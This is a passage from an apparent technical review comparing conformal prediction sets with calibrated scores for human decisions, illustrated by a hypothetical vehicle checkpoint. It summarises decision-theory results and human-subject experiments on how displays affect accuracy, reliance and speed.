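A risk-neutral operator could do better with a record of past sets and outcomes. If 25% of the vehicles listed as "truck or armoured carrier" had turned out to be carriers and none had been tanks, passing would have an expected loss of 2.5. Using such a record is the best an operator can do with the set alone, and it does not involve the 90% directly. The record is feasible with five labels, which allow only 32 sets, but twenty labels allow more than a million, most of which would never have appeared before.

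Sets can also save effort, which the loss table does not include. Examining each possibility takes attention, so someone facing a thousand categories may rationally check only a few, and a set helps them choose which ones. This advantage is small when there are only five vehicles to consider.

### When preparing for the worst is optimal

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, identify a goal for which sets do have a correct use. Their user wants a limit on the loss that holds with high probability, rather than the lowest average loss. In terms of costs, the system announces a limit b(X) for each image X, such that

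P(loss of the chosen action ≤ b(X)) ≥ 1 − α

The aim is to make the average limit as low as possible. In finance, this kind of target is known as value at risk.

They proved that the best policy is to find each action's worst loss across the labels in the set, then choose the action whose worst loss is smallest. For image C, the worst loss is 10 for passing and 3 for inspecting, so the operator inspects. For image D, the worst loss from passing is 0, so the operator passes.

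The result applies when the sets have marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, with α below 0.5, the operator knows the loss of every action for every label, and the set is the operator's only information about the label. "Best" means the best worst-case guarantee across all distributions of images and labels that fit the coverage, so another policy may do better on the actual traffic.

The set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, and whenever it does, the loss from an action can't exceed that action's largest loss over the labels in the set. Coverage alone gives no reason to expect a smaller loss, because for any policy, some distribution satisfies the coverage guarantee and always makes the true label the one in the set for which the chosen action has the largest loss.

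The rule passes image D despite the 14% chance of a tank, partly because the guarantee averages over all images. With 90% conditional coverage, the set for D would have to include the tank, and the worst-case rule would lead to an inspection. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develop the theory first for sets with this stronger coverage, which an engineer generally can't guarantee from data alone.

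Even conditional coverage would not fully solve the problem. If the tank's probability were 8%, a 90% set could leave it out, although the expected loss of passing would be 8. The 10% limit on how often the set may be wrong does not depend on how large the loss is when it is wrong, so raising the loss for a missed tank from 100 to a million would not change the decision for D.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive a rule for users who want a low expected loss but have only the set. It adds a penalty for what the set might have missed:

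estimated loss = worst loss inside the set + α × max(0, worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

With an α of 0.1, passing image D has an estimated loss of 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the operator inspects it. Passing image C has an estimated loss of 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 19, so the operator inspects it too.

At this checkpoint, however, the rule would have the operator inspect every vehicle. Even when the set contains no tank, as with image A, the clear truck, the estimated loss from passing is at least 10. Inspecting everything gives a loss of 3 per vehicle, twice that of passing everything in the traffic described above. The estimate for passing is high because it allows for all of the missed 10% being tanks, although tanks are only 1% of the traffic. The rule permits passing only when α is below 3%. An α of 2% requires at least 49 calibration cases and makes the sets larger.

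Wang and Dobriban derived the rule for sets with conditional coverage. They also apply it to ordinary conformal sets, where the evidence for it is experimental.

### When the scores are wrong

The decision to pass image C depends on its scores being calibrated. If 35% of vehicles with scores like C's were carriers, rather than 16%, the expected loss of passing would be 3.5, and the operator should inspect. A much smaller error in the tank's score would also change the decision. The tank's score in C is almost zero, but a true probability just above 1.4% would add more than 1.4 to the expected loss and raise the total above 3.

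A label shift like the earlier one, with carriers rising from 5% to 40% of vehicles, would also reverse the decision by raising the expected loss of passing to 7.1. The set and the worst-case decision to inspect would stay the same. If the scores are wrong, the set therefore protects the operator on C but not on D, because the tank's probability on D would have to fall from 14% to below 3% before passing became the right choice.

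Hullman and colleagues note that a low expected calibration error limits how much a user can lose by trusting the scores, if the possible losses are bounded. But the limit is loose, and it rises with the size of the losses. A checkpoint where one mistake causes a loss of 100 needs much more accurate scores than one where the largest possible loss is 10.

Scores can support good decisions even if they are only partly calibrated. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) considers decision calibration, a weaker condition than full calibration. To test for it, the engineer groups cases by the action that would be best if the scores were correct, then checks whether each label's average score matches its frequency within each group. If they match in every group, taking that action gives the best guaranteed expected result, even when other aspects of the scores' calibration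 are unknown.

The checkpoint has two actions and five labels, so this requires only ten comparisons. If passing was the recommended action for 1,000 vehicles and their average tank score was 0.4%, about four should be tanks. Such a small number varies a lot by chance, so the engineer would still need many labelled cases to check how often the most serious mistake occurs.

### What the operator knows and the camera does not

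Operators may have information that the model lacks. Suppose the operator hears an engine noise that is ten times as likely from a carrier as from a truck or bus. For image C, the probability of a carrier becomes

(10 × 0.16) / (10 × 0.16 + 0.84) = 0.66

and the expected loss of passing rises to 6.6. The score of 0.16 can be perfectly calibrated for what the camera sees and still lead to the wrong decision. With all the scores, the operator can at least make this correction, provided that the noise and the image are independent for each kind of vehicle. If a heavy load makes a truck both sound and look like a carrier, the calculation counts the same evidence twice.

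A set doesn't give the operator a number to correct. Its 90% coverage is an average over all vehicles, so coverage may be much lower among those that make the noise. The worst-case theorem no longer applies directly, because the operator now has information besides the set. Private information can also be a reason not to inspect. For example, an operator who recognizes the driver of a regular delivery truck may have good reason to ignore the carrier on the list.

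This complicates the usual argument for advising people. If operators know nothing that the model doesn't, Hullman and colleagues expect automation to give the best decisions, although an organization may keep a person in charge for liability reasons. If operators do know more, scores and coverage based on the camera alone leave out what they know. The most useful probability would be correct given both the model's estimate and the operator's own. To calibrate it, the engineer would need a record of operators' estimates as well as the images.

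In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) use the person's private information to build the set. Like the online method described earlier, their method starts from a list the person proposes and applies one threshold to the labels on it and another to the rest. They prove that this gives the smallest sets on average for any chosen limits on how often the system drops a true label or fails to add one. The engineer calibrates each threshold separately on past cases that include the person's proposals. Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for proposed labels and 0.85 for others. If the operator hears a tank's engine and proposes "truck or tank" for image D, the tank needs a softmax score of only 0.10 to stay on the list. Its score is 0.14, so it stays, and the worst-case rule leads to an inspection.

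Cases where the operator misses the true label may be rare, so the engineer may have to wait a long time to collect enough of them to set the threshold for adding labels.

### Sets built around the costs

Ordinary conformal methods often aim for short lists and ignore what the operator will do with them. Kiyani and colleagues proved that a risk-averse user with a well-designed set can do as well as one who knows all the true probabilities, but only for their goal of a limit that holds with high probability. The set has to take the costs into account:

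C(x) = {every label y for which the chosen action's loss is at most b(x)}

Risk-averse calibration (RAC) uses the model's scores to choose an action and a limit for each image. It adjusts one constant on the calibration set, which trades lower limits against higher coverage. Some images can get less than 90% coverage if others get more.

Given the checkpoint's losses, this design leaves only two useful lists. "Truck, bus or tractor" is paired with passing and a limit of 0, and the list of all five vehicles is paired with inspecting and a limit of 3. The operator therefore learns no more from the list than from a screen that displays "pass" or "inspect". RAC would also inspect C, with a 16% chance of a military vehicle, more readily than D, with 14%. It treats a missed carrier and a missed tank alike because the loss from either exceeds the limit of 0.

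Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on chest X-rays with four possible findings and four actions. The computer chose all the actions, so the experiment did not measure how doctors would use the sets. Acting on calibrated scores gave the highest average benefit, but led to no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. At an error rate of 2%, RAC reduced that share to below 10% and lowered the average benefit by less than 5%.

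This comparison depends heavily on the assumed losses. In the experiment, taking no action for a COVID-19 patient loses 10 points, testing one loses 2, and testing a healthy person loses 6. For a patient who has either COVID-19 or nothing, testing has the lower expected loss only when the probability of COVID-19 is above 43%. If leaving so many patients untreated is unacceptable, the assumed losses may understate the harm.

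Wang and Dobriban repeated the test after multiplying the losses for severe mistakes by ten, which lowers that break-even probability to about 6%. RAC's average loss then rose sharply at higher error rates. Wang and Dobriban's own method, risk-optimal conformal prediction (ROCP), designs sets for the rule with the penalty. It stayed stable and almost eliminated the worst mistakes. Its average loss was close to that of calibrated scores, but not lower. In a simplified driving test, ROCP matched or beat all the other methods, including calibrated scores.

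Another approach limits the average cost of missing labels instead of their number. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, summarize this method, called conformal risk control. At the checkpoint, a set could have a loss of 0 if it contains the true label, 10 if it omits a carrier and 100 if it omits a tank. The engineer lengthens the lists until

(total loss on the calibration cases + 100) / (n + 1) ≤ target

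The extra 100 allows for the worst possible loss on the next vehicle. A target of 0.5 therefore requires at least 199 calibration cases. The standard guarantee also requires that adding labels never increases the loss. The method limits the losses from omitted labels, but it doesn't determine what the operator should do with the lists.

Misses can also be concentrated in one action. Suppose the operator inspects 30% of vehicles and passes 70%. The sets could contain the true label for every inspected vehicle but only 86% of the passed ones, which still gives about 90% coverage overall. All the misses would then be among the passed vehicles, where they can do harm, whereas an inspection costs 3 whether or not the set is right. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) requires the sets to meet the coverage target for each action separately.

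A further problem arises when the action changes the outcome. Stopping a vehicle may affect whether the driver flees or opens fire, though it does not change the type of vehicle. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, give each action its own set of possible outcomes. A worst-case rule, which chooses the action with the best worst outcome, can favour sets that are wrong, because a set that omits a bad outcome makes its action look safer. With two actions whose sets each have 90% coverage, the chosen set could be wrong up to 20% of the time. Zheng and Jin therefore require 90% coverage for the outcome of the action that the rule chooses, and they prove that this is enough to justify the rule.

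### Showing the set and the scores together

A display could show the set with a score beside each label. For image C it would read "truck 82%, armoured carrier 16%", which is enough to estimate the expected loss of passing if the scores are calibrated and the omitted labels are harmless. For D it would read "truck 86%" and omit the tank. The display therefore has to include the scores of labels that are dangerous to miss, even when they are outside the set. At this checkpoint, it could show "tank" whenever that label scores 3% or more.

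The two kinds of percentage also need clear labels, because the scores for C's set add up to 98%, while its stated coverage is 90%. An operator who takes both as estimates of the same chance will misread at least one.

Hullman and colleagues suggest letting experts query a set about the outcomes that matter most to them. An operator could ask about a tank in image D and see that its score is 14%, but only if they thought to ask. The screen could also show the expected losses, as "pass 14, inspect 3". This saves the operator the arithmetic but depends on the engineer's loss values and on calibrated scores. It also makes private information harder to use, because an operator who hears an unusual engine can't correct the 14 without knowing which probabilities produced it.

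## Experiments comparing sets with scores and other displays

Decision theory describes what an ideal operator could do with each display. Real people overlook labels, get tired, and trust the screen too much or too little, so choosing between displays also requires experiments. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to the checkpoint's two screens. They recruited 600 people through Prolific, a website that pays study participants, and had each label 16 ImageNet photographs.

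The recruits formed four groups of 150. The first saw only the photograph. The second also saw the model's top label with its softmax score, the third its ten highest-scored labels with their scores, and the fourth a RAPS set with a coverage target of 95%. The sets listed labels in the model's order but without scores. Participants could choose any of the thousand labels by typing it or finding it in a tree of categories. If they pointed at a suggested label, they saw a typical photograph of it. They earned $4 plus 25 cents for each correct answer.

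People without help were right 41% of the time. Accuracy was 63% with the top label and its score, 64% with ten labels and 66% with sets. Help from the model raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, while the choice of display changed it by at most three. All three groups with help also did better than the model's top label alone, which was right for about 57% of the same mix of photographs.

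The mix of clean and corrupted images affects the comparison, because 12 of each person's 16 photographs had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. On the four clean ones, accuracy was 74% with the top label and its score, 76% with ten scored labels and 73% with sets. On the corrupted ones, it was 59%, 59% and 63%. Going by these rounded figures, sets give higher overall accuracy than a single score only if more than about a fifth of the images are corrupted, and higher accuracy than ten scored labels only if more than about two-fifths are. Operators at a checkpoint with mostly clear weather might be slightly more accurate with scores.

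### Easy images and hard ones

Zhang and colleagues called an image easy if the model gave the true label a softmax score of about 0.49 or more, and hard otherwise. They also divided each group by the size of the RAPS set. The table gives the share of correct answers for four kinds of image, with the share of displays that contained the true label in brackets.

| Photographs | Average set length | Top label and score | Ten labels and scores | Set |
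|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 91 | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

Sets did worst on the easy corrupted photographs, even though every display contained the true label for all of them. People who saw a single label had one suggestion to check, with a score of at least 49% beside it. People who saw a set had to choose from several labels with only their order as a guide, and they answered wrong one time in five. Accuracy was about the same for short sets (five labels on average) as for long ones (28), so length alone doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues think the scores may have helped, since people with ten scored labels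 did better than people with five unscored ones.

The sets' advantage came from photographs the model got wrong. For the ten hard corrupted images with shorter sets, the top label was always wrong. People shown that label with its score did worse than people without help, who were right 23.6% of the time. The sets contained the true label for nine of the ten images. People who saw the sets did best, but they named the right object in at most about half of the cases where it was on the list.

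With the longer sets, which averaged 91 labels, accuracy was 51.1%, no better than the 52.2% of people without help. The model could barely narrow down what these photographs showed, but people still recognized the object about half the time. The other two displays made people less accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding the model's predictions may be better for images like these. At the checkpoint, a list of all five vehicles already has that effect, because it rules none of them out.

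An engineer can't build a system that switches displays this way, because sorting images into easy and hard requires the true label. Set length is available for every image but is a poor substitute. The longer sets for easy corrupted photographs averaged 28 labels, and the shorter sets for hard ones averaged 30. Yet a single score worked best for these easy images, where the model's top label was always right, and sets worked best for the hard ones, where it was always wrong.

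Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each answer was from the truth in steps through the tree of categories, with a correct answer counting as zero. On the hard clean photographs with shorter sets, the average distance was 1.5 steps with sets, 1.8 with either of the scored displays and 2.4 without help. So even a wrong suggestion can bring people closer to the right answer. But the measure does not account for how much harm each mistake would do.

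### The choice of photographs

The experiment used 40 corrupted photographs, and the sets contained the true label for 38 of them (95%), the same rate as for the clean photographs. Across all the photographs with the same five corruptions, the sets contained the true label only about 80% of the time. The top label was right for 52% of the selected photographs and 43% of the larger collection, while the ten-label lists contained the true label for 70% of both. The selection therefore favoured the sets by about 15 points and the single label by about 10, but did not favour the ten-label lists.

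In *conformal prediction and people*, a blog post about the experiment she co-authored, Jessica Hullman (2024) writes that the team would ideally have included cases in which the stated coverage was false. Coverage held up fairly well under the corruptions they used, so they would have had to do a lot of deliberate picking of images to create such cases. She thinks the results apply best where an engineer chooses conformal prediction believing it will degrade gracefully, but doubts that engineers can usually judge this in advance.

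The missing cases probably matter most for hard images. Sets rarely miss the true label of an easy image, so when coverage drops to 80%, most misses are on hard images, where sets had their advantage. With typical corrupted photographs, the advantage might have been smaller or absent.

For clean photographs, the selection had the opposite effect and overrepresented long sets. Of the 25,000 clean images available to Zhang and colleagues, 56% had sets of at most one label, but half of the clean trials used images with relatively long sets, which averaged about 20 labels for easy images and 52 for hard ones. In ordinary use on clean images, the set would usually be a single label, so the operator would see almost the same screen as with a confidence score, but without the number.

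The experiment also can't separate the effect of varying the length from the effect of omitting scores, because the sets varied in length and had no scores, while the other displays had a fixed length and included scores. No group saw sets with scores, the combination that decision theory favours at the checkpoint, and no group saw scores recalibrated for the corrupted images. Zhang and colleagues propose a comparison with recalibrated scores as future work.

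The results in the table also rest on very few photographs, 20 for the easy corrupted kind and ten for each of the others. The statistical model accounts for differences between people but not between photographs. Its 95% interval for accuracy on the easy corrupted photographs is 85.5% to 93.4% with the single score and 75.1% to 83.6% with sets, so chance differences between recruits probably don't explain the gap, but a different 20 photographs could change it.

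### Sets against a fixed list of three

Cresswell and colleagues asked more narrowly whether it helps people when the length of a list varies with the model's uncertainty. Their main trial recruited 450 people through Prolific, 50 for each combination of three tasks and three displays. The displays were a top-3 list, a RAPS set, and no help from the model. They left out the softmax scores and the model's ranking so that only the length of the list could indicate uncertainty.

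In one task, people saw a photograph of an everyday object from an odd angle for 0.22 seconds, then chose its name from 20 possible labels. In another, they chose which of ten emotions a Reddit comment expressed. In the last, they chose which of 20 labels, such as politician or sports team, described a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence. Everyone practised on 20 examples before the 50 or 100 that counted, and the screen showed the correct answer after each one.

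To make the comparison fair, Cresswell and colleagues measured how often the top-3 lists missed the true label on the calibration set, then used that rate as the error rate for the conformal sets. Both displays showed the resulting coverage. The effect size d in the table is the difference in average accuracy between two groups, divided by the standard deviation among people within a group.

| Task | Top label right | Top-3 coverage | Set coverage | Average set length | d, sets against top-3 | d, sets against no help |
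|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

People did better with sets than with top-3 lists on all three tasks. The effects were medium by the usual convention but modest in percentage points. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets and 55.4% with top-3 lists, even though the sets contained the true emotion slightly less often.

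The statistical evidence is fairly sound. Cresswell and colleagues preregistered the trial but changed the planned test and replaced one text dataset, which turned out to contain many non-English sentences. Their tests were also one-sided, so they checked only whether sets were better. Two-sided tests would double the reported p-values to 0.02, 0.04 and 0.002. The agreement across three unrelated tasks is stronger evidence than any single p-value.

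This trial doesn't show that sets are better than scores, because no group saw scores. The gain from sets was largest when the set had a single label. The top-3 list was a weak comparison in those cases, since it always added two wrong labels to a right one. A single-label set gives the operator the model's top label and a hint that the model is confident, as "truck, 97%" does. Showing the top label with its score might therefore have worked as well in these cases, as it did on Zhang and colleagues' easy images.

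The wording on the screen may also have affected the results. For one comment, people saw that there was "a 92% probability the answer is one of" three emotions. This presents marginal coverage as the chance that that particular set is right, so anyone who took it literally would have trusted some lists too much and others too little. The same wording appeared with the top-3 lists, so it doesn't obviously favour either display.

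On two of the three tasks, people with sets were less accurate than the model's top label. On the emotion task, the model was right 67.2% of the time and people with sets 59.1%. A designer who cared only about accuracy would automate those two tasks. On the photographs of objects, every group was more accurate than the model, including people without help. The recruits had little information that the model lacked, because Cresswell and colleagues showed them the same cropped picture or the same text.

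Cresswell and colleagues ran an additional test with 100 new recruits, using a weaker model for the objects (61.1% accuracy instead of 83.3%). Going from the weaker to the stronger model raised people's accuracy much more with sets than with top-3 lists, although coverage rose by a similar amount for both. The stronger model produced far more sets with a single label, whereas a top-3 list always has three. If an army improves its classifier, a display of fixed length will hide much of the improvement from the operator.

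### Length and speed

People are less accurate with longer sets, but harder images often have longer sets. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on hard clean photographs was 74.2% with sets of about eight labels and 52.8% with sets of about 52, although the sets contained the true label equally often. Some of that drop is due to the difficulty of the images. Cresswell and colleagues found that even people who saw no sets did worse on the cases for which the model would have produced long ones.

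The researchers tried to isolate the effect of set length with 50 more recruits for the emotions task. They kept the model and coverage target the same but tuned RAPS less carefully, which made the sets longer, averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. At any given set length, people did about as well as before, so the drop seems to come from having fewer single-label sets. But with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.3 points, the 2.2-point drop could easily be chance.

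*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. It groups images of similar difficulty and looks only at sets that contain the true label. Smaller sets were associated with higher accuracy unless the task was very easy. However, the participants had to choose from the set, while the operators considered here do not.

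Simple models of behaviour show how much length could matter. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes two imaginary users. An expert verifier always recognizes the true label if it is on the list, so only coverage matters:

P(correct) = P(Y ∈ C(X))

A random guesser picks any label on the list with equal probability, so length matters a great deal:

P(correct) = average of 1{Y ∈ C(X)} / |C(X)|

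where |C(X)| is the number of labels in the set. For sets of 30 labels that contain the true one 90% of the time, the verifier would be right in 90% of cases and the guesser in 3%. Zhang and colleagues' recruits were right in 45%, about what a half-and-half mix of the two would achieve. That comparison is rough, because real people could also search for labels outside the set. A trained operator who knows all five vehicles should be nearer to the verifier on a clear image. In thick fog, nobody can verify much, and the operator may end up guessing like anyone else.

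Sets did not make people consistently faster. Zhang and colleagues' participants took about 20 minutes for the 16 photographs, and slightly longer with sets or ten labels than with one label or none. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people with sets had the lowest average times on objects and names, but people without help were fastest on emotions. The difference was clear only for names, with d = 0.9 against both other displays. All groups took longer on cases with longer sets, and sets with a single label saved the most time.

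At a checkpoint, sets might therefore save a few seconds on clear images and none on hazy ones. Neither experiment tested people under pressure to decide quickly. People saw the photographs of objects for only 0.22 seconds, but then had as long as they liked to answer. An operator with a vehicle rolling towards the barrier may read only the first label, so a set whose labels aren't in the model's order could do worse than these results suggest.

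### Trust and reliance

A useful display leads people to follow the model when it is right and to look elsewhere when it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues counted the recruits who took every one of their answers from the display:

| Display | Clean photographs | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Top label and score | 39% | 3% |
| Ten labels and scores | 95% | 25% |
| Set | 90% | 48% |

About 60% of people shown a single label searched the tree of categories for a better one, compared with 23% to 28% in the other two groups. People can see at once when a single suggestion doesn't fit, but a list of 30 labels nearly always includes something plausible. Nearly half of the people with sets never looked beyond the list, even on the corrupted photographs. That was reasonable in this experiment because the sets almost always contained the true label, but it would be dangerous if coverage fell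 without warning, for example in the first fog of winter.

Cresswell and colleagues found that people chose from the set at a rate close to its stated coverage. For emotions, the stated coverage was 92%, and people chose from the set 92% of the time and from the top-3 list 94% of the time. They suggest that sets may communicate better when to trust the model. The evidence for this is thin, because the differences are only one or two points and people can match the stated coverage without knowing when the set is wrong. Someone who rejected the set in eight random cases out of 100 would also have a rate of 92%, but the set would have contained the right answer in about seven of those eight cases.

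Varun Babbar, Umang Bhatt and Adrian Weller compared RAPS sets with the top label alone in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022). According to Zhang and colleagues, people shown sets reported more trust in the model and found it more useful, but the groups of 15 were too small to detect a difference in accuracy. With groups that small, a test would detect an effect of d = 0.5 only about a quarter of the time.

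Cresswell and colleagues also object that Babbar and his co-authors hand-picked the photographs to highlight cases where the top label was wrong or the sets were short. Photographs chosen this way are not exchangeable with the calibration cases and may make sets look more useful than they would be on ordinary images.

After the last photograph, Zhang and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to have the same display in another round, instead of asking them to rate it. The average was $1.70 for the top label, $1.84 for ten labels and $1.78 for sets. The displays had raised people's earnings by less than a dollar, with sets raising them slightly more than the other two. People overvalued all three displays and did not notice which had helped most. An army that asks its operators which display they prefer may therefore learn little about which one works.

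### From crowd workers to operators

Both teams assigned displays at random, so differences between their groups reflect the displays or chance, not the kind of person who prefers each display. Some of the findings reflect limits that trained operators share, since anyone takes longer to read ten labels than one, and a confident wrong label can mislead experts too. But several features of these studies make it risky to apply their numbers to a checkpoint.

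ImageNet has a thousand labels, including many breeds of dog, and few people could name them all, so a prediction set can supply a label the person would not have thought of. An operator who deals with five kinds of vehicle already knows their names, so a set can only serve as a reminder. This removes part of the benefit that Zhang and colleagues measured. Cresswell and colleagues' tasks, with sets of about two labels out of 10 or 20, are more like the checkpoint in this respect.

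Participants also earned the same amount for every correct answer, so they had no reason to prefer one kind of mistake to another. They named what they saw rather than deciding whether to stop it. Cresswell and colleagues balanced their tasks so that every label was equally common, but at the checkpoint only one vehicle in a hundred might be a tank. An operator who has seen "truck or tank" fifty times, and found a truck each time, may stop taking "tank" seriously, an effect that neither experiment could show.

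The recruits also had only the picture or the text, without the private information that an operator may have. That information could make sets more useful than in the experiments, by helping the operator choose between the labels, or less useful, because the operator may not need the suggestions. Hullman would have preferred to study medical decisions, she writes in the comments under her post, but access to physicians is hard to get. (Studies with clinicians do exist, and some people gain more from sets than others do.)

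Time is perhaps the largest gap. Zhang and colleagues' recruits labelled 16 images and Cresswell and colleagues' at most 100, plus practice, while an operator may see that many vehicles in a morning and use the same screen for a year. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice, most of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with the way people change as they get used to it. They split the effect of advice into two parts:

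total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change in outcomes when people first get the advice. The habituation effect is the further change after they have had it on every earlier case. For example, sets might at first raise the share of correct decisions at the checkpoint by five percentage points. After a month, operators might be so used to singleton sets that they wave those vehicles through without looking, which lowers the share by seven points. The total effect would then be a loss of two points, but an hour-long study would measure something close to the five-point gain.

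Wang and Baiocchi list three possible effects of habituation: people increasingly over-rely on the advice, grow tired of it and ignore it, or gradually learn when to trust it. Feedback probably affects which of these happens. Cresswell and colleagues' recruits learned the right answer after every case, so they could find out within minutes how reliable the sets were. Checkpoint staff may get no such feedback on the vehicles they let through.

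More recent theory has not filled these gaps. In March 2025, Hullman and colleagues wrote that the value of conformal sets to human decisions "remains elusive". An army could help answer the question by running its own trial comparing sets, calibrated scores for the dangerous labels, and sets with those scores added. The trial would have to use real operators, reflect the real consequences of errors, and include days on which coverage fails.

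Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that would also capture changes over time, though it would need some adapting for sets because their framework is for advice that recommends a single action. One group of operators would have the display throughout, a second would never have it, a third would gain it at staggered dates, and a fourth would start with it and lose it at staggered dates. Comparing operators who have just lost the display with those who never had it gives what they call the skilling effect. At the checkpoint, this comparison would show whether operators who have relied on the lists for six months can still recognize an armoured carrier when the system is down.

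## Experiments that confine people to the options in the set

In the trials described so far, people could reject every label in the set, and they often misjudged when to do so. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed a system that requires the person to pick a label from the set, so good results no longer depend on knowing when to trust the set. They point out that aircraft systems already restrict what pilots can do in normal operation.

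Under this rule, a person is bound to be wrong whenever the set omits the true label:

P(correct) = P(set contains the true label) × P(person picks it when it is there)

A lower error rate raises the first factor but makes the lists longer, which usually lowers the second. The figures below are invented to show how this could look at the checkpoint.

| Error rate | Average list length | True label on the list | Person picks it when listed | Accuracy |
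|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 99% | 78% | 77% |
| 5% | 2.6 | 95% | 88% | 84% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 90% | 92% | 83% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 80% | 97% | 78% |

The best error rate here is 5%, and there is no special reason to use the customary 10%. Straitouri and colleagues therefore choose the error rate that gives people the highest accuracy. A calibration set of n cases allows only n different thresholds, so the designer can compare them all. Choosing the rate this way loses the ordinary marginal guarantee, which holds only if the designer chooses the error rate without looking at the calibration set.

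### Predicting what people will choose

To compare thresholds without a trial for each one, the engineer has to predict how often people would pick the true label from a given list. Straitouri and colleagues start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each answer to each kind of image when they work alone. They then assume that

P(person picks y from the set) = C(y, y) / (sum of C(y, y′) over the labels y′ in the set)

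where y is the true label and C(y, y′) is the share of people who, without help, call it y′. Suppose that operators who see an armoured carrier call it a carrier 60% of the time, a tank 20%, a truck 15%, a bus 3% and a tractor 2%. With the list "truck or armoured carrier", the formula predicts that 0.60/0.75, or 80%, would choose correctly.

The formula assumes that people whose preferred answer is unavailable choose among the remaining labels in fixed proportions. This may well be false, since someone who took the carrier for a tank would probably switch to "armoured carrier" rather than "truck".

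Straitouri and colleagues tested the system on photographs in ten categories, using this formula to simulate every user. The simulated person was right 94.7% of the time alone, and three networks were right 92.8% to 96.4% of the time. With tuned sets, the simulated person was right 98.7% to 99.0% of the time, compared with 96.7% to 98.0% for the best fixed-length lists. In other simulations, a person and a classifier that were each right half the time alone were right 68% of the time together. More accurate simulated people did best with larger sets that had a lower error rate, so an error rate tuned on novices could be too high for trained operators.

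The gain persisted even when Straitouri and colleagues simulated a person who did no better with a list than without one, unless the list had a single label. Many of the sets contained only the true label, which left the person nothing to decide. Part of the benefit of a strict system therefore comes from automation, even though a person still clicks on the answer.

### Strict and lenient systems tested on people

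In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested the idea with 2,751 participants recruited through Prolific. The participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy photographs in 16 categories, such as truck, boat and bear. For each photograph, the researchers worked out every set that any threshold could produce, which gave 19,200 image-set pairs and about ten answers per pair.

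In the strict version, people could choose only from the set. In the lenient version, they could also select "Other" and pick any of the remaining labels. If a set was empty, people in both versions could choose from all 16 labels. People without help were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier 84.8%.

The strict version gave higher accuracy at every competitive error rate. The two versions were equally accurate only at high error rates, where so many sets were empty that people in both versions mostly worked alone and accuracy fell back towards 76%.

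Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by counting two kinds of answer in the lenient version. People sometimes found the true label when the set omitted it, but these cases were consistently fewer than those in which they answered wrongly even though the set contained it. This count doesn't prove much by itself, because some of those people would also have picked a wrong label from the set in the strict version. The direct comparison of accuracy is better evidence, and with this many answers the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

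The study tested only one task, with one classifier and one level of noise, and the participants were crowd workers. It cost £7,150 without any specialists, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that trials with doctors or other experts would cost far more.

### Finding the best error rate with fewer answers

The study also tested a way of tuning the error rate without the confusion-matrix formula. The system tries different thresholds on real users and drops any that clearly do worse than another. With 120 calibration photographs, there are 120 thresholds to compare, and a plain search has to try each one many times.

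Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez reduce the work with an assumption they call counterfactual monotonicity. They assume that a person who picks the true label from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. It follows that a person who misses the true label when it is in the list would also have missed it in any longer list.

Suppose image B, the hazy one, shows an armoured carrier, and an operator sees "truck, armoured carrier or bus". The shorter lists are "truck or armoured carrier" and "truck". If the operator picks the carrier, the assumption implies that they would also have succeeded with the two-label list. They would certainly have failed with the one-label list, which omits the carrier. If the operator picks the truck, the assumption implies that they would also have failed with the four-label and five-label lists, so only the result for the two-label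 list is unknown.

One answer therefore tells the system about many thresholds. By starting in the middle and halving what remains, it can get a result for all 120 thresholds from about seven answers. The proven limit on the number of extra mistakes, compared with using the best error rate from the start, shrinks accordingly:

from √(t × m × log T) to √(t × log m × log T)

Here t is the number of answers so far, T is the planned total, and m is the number of thresholds. Both expressions leave out constant factors. With 120 thresholds, the second expression is about five times smaller than the first. In 30 replays of the recorded answers, the searches that used the assumption made clearly fewer extra mistakes than those that didn't. They also found error rates at which people were more accurate than at the rate chosen with the confusion-matrix formula, which suggests that the formula describes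 real choices poorly.

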